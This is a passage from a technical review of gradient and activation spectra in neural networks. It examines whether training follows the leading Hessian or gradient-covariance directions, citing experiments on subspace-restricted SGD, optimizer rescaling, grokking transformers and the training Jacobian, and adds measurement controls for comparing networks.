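Liu and colleagues used the gradient spectra mainly to classify changes in architecture. Some, such as giving the input and output embeddings separate weights, mostly changed the activation spectrum. Limiting attention to a sliding window mostly changed the gradient spectrum, as did adding a new path for token embeddings into the attention values.

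The sliding-window result could also be explained by longer sequences, which went from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens in the same step of the model series. Each row of the gradient matrix is an average over a sequence. Suppose the mean gradient has a squared length of 1, and individual tokens vary around it independently with a total variance of 1,000. The mean then accounts for 51% of the uncentred variance in averages over 1,024 tokens, and 98% over 65,536 tokens. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but longer sequences alone could make the gradients look more concentrated. The new embedding path is better evidence because the sequence length stayed the same.

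In one of two controls for the reliability of the spectra, Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer design three times from different random seeds, with a batch size of 16. At step 3,000, both the activation and the gradient spectra were nearly identical across the three runs. This is encouraging for comparisons of spectral shape, but the control covers only one design at one checkpoint and does not test whether the principal directions represent the same things.

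The second control varied the choice of weight matrix. In one run of a 12-layer model, the last layer's query, value, attention-output and feed-forward-output matrices had different concentrations, and their effective ranks evolved differently during training. Liu and colleagues report that the choice does not affect their classification of architectures, but they show the comparison for only one architecture. They use the attention-output matrix because its role, unlike that of the value matrix, is the same in all their variants. Even so, because of the symmetry between value and output projections, the function the network computes does not determine the attention-output matrix's gradient spectrum.

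#### Learned and unlearned patterns

In a simplified model of modular arithmetic, Liu and colleagues prove that the activation spectrum reflects how much the network has learned, while the gradient spectrum depends on how much it still has to learn. Each pattern in the task has a learning rate κ, and its strength grows towards its target of 1 as 1 − e^(−κt). Its activation variance is the square of that strength, and its gradient variance is κ²e^(−2κt).

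If two patterns have κ = 2 and κ = 1, their gradient variances start at 4 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. At t = 0.69 the variances are equal and the effective rank is 2. By t = 2 the slower pattern (κ = 1) dominates and the effective rank of the gradients has fallen to 1.28, while that of the activations has reached 1.98. The network has learned most of both patterns by then, so the low gradient rank reflects only that one is less fully learned than the other. This applies to loss gradients but not to output gradients.

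### Comparing two networks

Before interpreting a difference in effective rank, a researcher should hold the measurement itself fixed:

- the probe examples, their number and their length
- the loss or output, and the variables with respect to which the gradients are taken
- the meaning of one row, including how many tokens it averages over
- centring, any scaling of the gradients, and the number of components kept
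- the mode of any batch normalization.

Comparisons between networks should also match the stage of training. Liu and colleagues compare runs at equal loss, at equal numbers of training tokens and at equal fractions of the training schedule, and rely mostly on equal loss. Any of these can be reasonable, but the choice matters because a network that learns faster will have a lower loss after the same number of tokens. Several seeds per network are also needed to tell whether a difference between networks exceeds the ordinary variation between seeds.

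A researcher can easily test the effect of rescaling in a ReLU network by multiplying each unit's incoming weights by a random factor, dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor and recomputing the spectrum. If moderate factors change the effective rank by as much as it differs between two networks, that difference is weak evidence about the functions they compute. The comparison is fairer if the researcher first balances the incoming and outgoing weights of every unit in both networks.

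Some of these conditions cannot be met when the architectures differ, because no weight matrix in one network corresponds to a matrix in the other. The kernel's eigenvectors are still comparable through their scores on the same examples. Rescaling can reorder the eigenvectors, so comparing the spaces spanned by groups of them is safer than matching them one by one.

Models can also be compared by their outputs alone. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) computed the distances between each model's next-token distributions for every pair of contexts, using a measure derived from the Fisher matrix. The pairs were ranked similarly across ten models with different architectures and 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with an average correlation of 0.88. For distances between middle-layer activations, the average correlation was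 0.62. Output distances are safer to compare because they do not depend on any choice of internal coordinates. But models trained to predict similar text should largely agree on them anyway, so high agreement does not establish that two models reach their predictions by the same internal steps.

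## Whether learning follows the leading directions

Experiments since 2024 contradict the idea that a network learns in the few directions where its gradients concentrate, and that the leading ones record what it has learned. Training usually stalls when researchers confine it to the leading directions, and it continues about as well as before when they remove those directions. The idea seems plausible because training moves a network against its average loss gradient.

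### The tiny-subspace result

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, 2018) trained image classifiers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. During training, they computed the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set and measured the fraction of the gradient's squared norm that lay in the span of the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. This fraction started small and soon rose close to 1 in a fully connected network on handwritten digits and in two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

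After about 100 steps, the span of the top ten eigenvectors changed little, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The span of the next ten kept changing.

To first order, a step −ηg lowers the loss by η|g|², where η is the learning rate and g the gradient. If g lies almost entirely in the top subspace, a step using only its component in that subspace should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that gradient descent *may* happen mostly in this subspace, though their title omits the "may".

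One of their controls already made the result hard to interpret as learning. They used the cosine between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian, as an easily computed proxy for concentration. The cosine was 0.96 or 0.97 for networks trained on the digits with correct labels and still 0.86 with random labels, so gradients concentrate even when there is no general rule to learn.

*Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) reproduced the gradient's concentration along the top Hessian eigenvectors without using a network. It modelled each logit's gradient as a random vector shared by all examples plus a random residual for each example. The shared vectors contribute to both the average gradient and the top of the Hessian, so the two align. With ten classes and 1,000 parameters, 71% of the squared gradient lay along the top ten eigenvectors.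 Fort and Ganguli also found that gradients in real networks clustered by logit even before training. Concentration therefore needs only a small number of outputs whose gradients are similar across examples.

These results concern the Hessian, but they carry over to the gradient covariance. In three small ten-class networks, Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, found that the top nine eigenvectors of the two matrices span almost the same space. The average gradients of the ten classes, after subtracting the overall mean, span nearly the same space too. (Their weighted sum is zero, so only nine are independent.)

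### Training with and without the top directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested directly whether learning follows the leading directions. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences. Once the top subspace held more than 95% of the gradient's length, on a smoothed average, they switched to one of two modified versions of SGD. One kept only the part of each update inside the top subspace, and the other kept only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

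Updates confined to the top subspace stopped lowering the loss and slowly raised it in the long run. Updates with that subspace removed lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, even though they discarded most of each step. The networks were not close to the end of training when they switched to these updates, with training accuracy of about 53% for the convolutional network and about 69% for the transformer.

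Song and colleagues traced the concentration to the randomness of small batches. When they switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, the share of the gradient in the top subspace fell almost immediately to near zero, and it returned when they switched back. Yet with a small learning rate, the two methods follow nearly the same path through parameter space. The gradient's direction at a single step can therefore be a poor guide to the overall direction of training.

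### A steep valley with a gentle floor

Song and colleagues explain this with a valley that has steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Their simplest example has two parameters, x and y, a loss of ½(1000x² + y²), and a learning rate of 0.0001. Each batch either adds 100xy to this loss or subtracts 100xy from it, so the two batch losses average to the original loss.

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), and 99.8% of its squared length lies along x. But the random batch adds or subtracts 50 along x, so the next step takes x to either 0.004 or 0.014, and the average loss due to x rises from 0.050 to 0.053. The step along y lowers the loss by only 0.000025 on average, but these small decreases accumulate, while decreases along x do not. Without the noise, x would shrink by 10% per step. After 100 steps the gradient would no longer lie mostly along x, with components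 of about 0.0003 along x and 0.495 along y.

The same calculation works for any direction v. Let m be the component of the average gradient along v, h the curvature along v, s the variance of the per-example gradients along v, and B the batch size. If the loss is roughly quadratic, a step along v changes it on average by

−ηm² + ½η²h(m² + s/B).

The eigenvalue of a principal direction v of the centred loss-gradient covariance is the variance of the gradient along v. A large eigenvalue therefore hinders progress along v unless the average gradient there is also large. Gur-Ari and colleagues keep only the first-order term in their argument, which leaves out this effect of the variance.

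In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyze quadratic losses in many dimensions. They prove that if the steep and flat directions differ enough in curvature, there is a range of learning rates at which steps in the steep directions raise the loss while steps in the flat directions lower it. At the point above, this range runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4, which includes the learning rate of 0.0001.

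A large learning rate η can also make the gradient point mostly across the valley, even without noise. Full-batch gradient descent then overshoots the valley floor and bounces between the walls. This happens when the largest curvature is near 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. Song and colleagues found that here too, confining updates to the top subspace stalled training, while removing that subspace from the updates did no harm.

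### Removing the covariance's own leading directions

*DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche et al., 2025) repeated the removal test with the centred covariance of per-example loss gradients. It kept a running estimate of the covariance's leading directions and removed them from every update, using 100 directions for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and 200 for a ResNet-18 on a 200-class image dataset. Over five random seeds, the filtered networks reached slightly lower training loss and slightly higher accuracy than ordinary SGD at the same point in training, although the filter removed most of the gradient's norm.

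Nicolas and colleagues conclude that these directions contain essentially noise. That description is reasonable for optimization but not for interpreting the network, because a direction can carry information about the examples and still contribute nothing to the next step. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, with gradient (10, 0.1) on every example of one and (−10, 0.1) on every example of the other. The centred covariance is diag(100, 0), and its leading direction separates the classes perfectly. But the average gradient is (0, 0.1), so the next full-batch step is entirely along the direction with a zero eigenvalue.

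### Small subspaces in which training does work

Training can still work in some small subspaces. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation. They ranked the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the current gradient each one holds, instead of by curvature, and kept enough of them to capture nearly all of the gradient. With a search for the best step length, training in this subspace matched unrestricted training on four equations. A small subspace can be enough for a single step because any one gradient spans a one-dimensional subspace, and a step restricted to it loses nothing. The subspace worked because they chose it afresh from each gradient, so its small size does not mean that all of learning fits in a few fixed directions.

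In some tasks, the parameters also move along the outlier directions. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) gives the clearest example, proving that in two simplified classification problems, both the path of SGD and the outlier eigenvectors align with the same low-dimensional space. In such problems, most of the learning consists of telling the classes apart. The proof also covers runs that end in a poor classifier, so alignment does not imply successful learning. Song and colleagues' main test is compatible with these results because it began only after the networks had learned a good deal, and earlier progress may have followed the top directions more closely.

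In language models, even identifying the subspace the gradient occupies is harder. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) computed the top 128 directions of the averaged gradient of single layers in Pythia-160M, once from each half of the same batch. Only about 39 of the 128 appeared in both. The two estimates were 0.73 of the maximum distance apart, almost the same as the 0.74 between estimates from different points in training. Nearly all of the apparent change during training was therefore sampling error, not evidence that the network had moved on to learning something else. These are directions within one averaged gradient matrix, not principal directions across examples.

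### How optimizers change the directions

Most large networks train with optimizers that rescale the gradient before applying it. Song and colleagues measured the size of the resulting step per unit of gradient, inside and outside the top subspace, while training their transformer on full batches. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps.

| Optimizer | Inside the top subspace | Outside it |
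|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

The optimizers with larger steps outside the top subspace also trained faster. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the parts of the update inside and outside the top subspace separately and found a similar result. The outside part strongly affected training speed, while the inside part mattered mainly for stability.

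*AMUSE* (2026) reports the same split in a language model with 124 million parameters. The gradient lay largely in the top 30 Hessian directions, but the Muon optimizer's updates lay mostly outside them. Updates and gradients can therefore have different leading directions, even at the same point in a training run.

### Three estimators in a grokking transformer

Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, asked which of these spectra finds the directions in which features form. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and examined only the 131,072 attention weights. The study compares three ways of choosing directions:

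- **Stacked updates.** Subtract each saved copy of the weights from the next, stack the 20 most recent differences and take the top three singular vectors.
- **Stacked gradients.** Do the same with the average loss gradient on a fixed batch of 512 examples, computed at each of the 20 most recent copies.
- **Per-example gradients.** At a single moment, take the three leading principal directions of the centred gradient covariance over 512 examples.

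Xu scored each direction by its effect on "centroids", which are gradients of the correct answer's logit with respect to the embedded input. Under a recent hypothesis, a network's features appear as linear structure in these vectors. Xu moved the attention weights a short way along each direction and measured the mean squared change in the centroids of 1,024 number pairs. The coupling ratio is this change divided by the median change for 20 random directions.

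The table gives the highest ratio reached during training, averaged over the top three directions. The update figures come from one random seed, and the gradient figures are means over three seeds.

| Operation | Stacked updates | Stacked gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9.0 | 220 |
| Subtraction | 3.5 | 191 |
| Multiplication | 3.5 | 215 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 121 |

#### A nearly circular measure

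Xu then stacked fewer gradients. For addition, the ratio for the leading direction rose from 140 with 40 gradients to 212 with 20 and 648 with one, which is the average gradient at a single moment. Stacking therefore does not raise the ratio. Xu calls the value of 648 near-tautological. The weight gradient and the centroids are both products of the same derivatives inside the network, so by the chain rule a step along one tends to change the other a great deal.

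Comparing with random directions also makes large ratios easy to get. If the centroids were equally sensitive to 1,000 of the 131,072 dimensions and insensitive to the rest, any direction within those 1,000 would score about 131. A ratio in the hundreds shows that a direction avoids the many weight changes that do almost nothing, but not that it corresponds to a particular feature.

The per-example directions scored well too. This table follows one addition run.

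| Stage | Per-example gradients | One average gradient | Stacked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Step 2,000 | 92 | 63 | 61 |
| After grokking | 431 | 643 | 174 |

The leading per-example direction had a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.35 with the average gradient, so it is mostly separate from the next full-batch step. Xu infers that at least four dimensions strongly affect the centroids. But per-example gradients come from the same internal derivatives, so the circularity applies to them too. A ratio of 27 in a network that has learned nothing is a sign of this. The sixteenfold rise during training is more informative than the final value, though it could reflect sensitivity concentrating in fewer directions as well as features forming.

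#### Four tasks at once

Xu also trained one transformer on all four operations, with shared layers and a separate output for each task. It reached at least 99% accuracy on every operation, but the leading directions of its stacked updates had ratios between 0.1 and 0.9, worse than random directions. When Xu computed the gradient of each task's loss separately and stacked those gradients, the ratios reached about 20 to 45 for most tasks and 12 to 22 for multiplication.

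Xu attributes the failure to the four tasks pulling the shared weights in different directions, so that their sum is a compromise that matches none of them. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to separate tasks before averaging. But the comparison switches from updates to gradients as well as from pooled to separate tasks, so it doesn't show that pooling alone caused the failure. It would also help to know whether directions from addition's gradients affect subtraction's centroids less than they affect addition's. If they did not, the directions would be generally sensitive rather than specific to a task.

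#### Restricting the attention updates

Finally, Xu restricted the attention weights during training so that each step could move them only within the three chosen directions, or only outside them. All other weights trained normally. Xu applied the restriction either to AdamW's final update or to the gradient before AdamW processed it. Controls used three random directions, redrawn at every step. The table gives the average step, over three seeds, at which accuracy on new pairs reached 98%.

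| Restriction on the attention weights | Addition, update | Multiplication, update | Addition, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,342 | 3,208 | 3,358 |
| Remove the chosen three | 2,758 | 2,942 | 3,300 |
| Keep only the chosen three | 1,683 | 1,692 | 1,525 |
| Remove a random three | 3,417 | 3,208 | 3,358 |
| Keep only a random three | 1,467 | 1,567 | 1,425 |

Keeping three dimensions made the network grok about twice as early, and random dimensions worked at least as well as chosen ones. Removing the chosen directions did not prevent grokking. The removal seemed to speed up grokking when Xu restricted the update, but not when Xu restricted the gradient. Xu concludes that the gain comes from the low rank of the updates rather than their directions, and that the chosen directions help diagnose feature formation but are not a unique cause of it.

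This conclusion is well supported for directions but less certain for rank, because Xu tried only rank three and the restriction changes more than rank. Three random directions out of 131,072 retain, on average, about 0.5% of an update's length, so the attention weights hardly moved in the first version of the experiment, and that may be what helped. Training with the attention weights frozen would test this. In the second version, AdamW rescales each coordinate separately after the restriction, so the final updates no longer lie in a three-dimensional space.

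### Which initial directions training changes

Another way to look for learning is to measure how the trained weights depend on the initial ones. In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) treated training as a function from initial to final parameters and computed its matrix of derivatives, the training Jacobian. When a singular value is 1 and its input and output directions match, a small change to the initial weights along that direction survives training unaltered. Training shrinks the change if the singular value is below 1 and amplifies it if the value is above 1.

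For a quadratic loss and very small steps, a direction with curvature h has the singular value e^(−ht), where t is the training time, so the value stays at 1 in flat directions and approaches 0 in steep ones.

Belrose and Scherlis computed the full matrix for a network with 4,810 parameters, trained on small images of digits. About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to 1, about 500 were larger and about 750 smaller. Moving the trained weights along the directions with singular values near 1 had almost no effect on predictions for test images, but changed predictions for random noise and for images with inverted colours.

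They then restricted training to different subspaces from the start. About 300 of the directions contracted by training were enough to learn the task. The preserved directions were useless until the subspace had around 4,000 dimensions, and by then it included many directions that were not really preserved.

This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that training works well outside the top subspace, because they removed only about as many directions as there are classes. Removing ten of 4,810 directions leaves nearly all of the roughly 1,800 that training does not simply preserve.

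The preserved subspace was similar across random starting weights and for networks trained on shuffled labels, but it almost disappeared when white noise replaced the training images. The structure of the inputs therefore largely determines which directions training can use, before the labels have any influence.

Belrose and Scherlis computed the derivatives of an untrained network's log-probabilities on test images with respect to its parameters. About 600 directions had almost no effect on the outputs. These are the last principal directions of the output-gradient covariance, and they overlapped strongly with the directions that training later preserved. In this network, the last principal directions at initialization partly predicted where learning would not happen.

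The Jacobian alone does not measure how far training moves the weights. If the loss had a constant slope along some direction, training would move every starting point the same distance along it, and the singular value would still be 1. Belrose and Scherlis checked the movement separately and found that the weights changed little along the preserved directions. Most of the evidence comes from one very small network.

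### Past learning and the next step

To predict the next step from a leading direction, a researcher needs to know the average gradient's component along that direction and how the optimizer rescales the gradient. Predicting whether the loss will fall also requires the curvature and the batch noise. The eigenvalue gives only part of the noise term. Output gradients are even less useful for predicting the next step, because they do not include the errors that drive it.

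The relation to past learning is less direct. In the two-parameter valley, suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 1. Without noise, x would fall to 0.01 within 44 steps, while y would hardly move. The large gradients along x later in training would then correspond to something the network learned early and that training now maintains against the noise, while the much smaller gradient along y would correspond to what the network is still learning.

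But x could also have started at zero. The batch noise would soon push it to the same typical distance from the valley floor, and the gradient covariance would look the same, even though there was never anything to learn along x. The direction would then reflect only the steepness of the valley wall, not past learning or future progress. The spectrum of a single trained network cannot distinguish these histories, but saved copies from earlier in training can, because they show whether the weights moved along the direction and whether the network's behaviour changed when they did.
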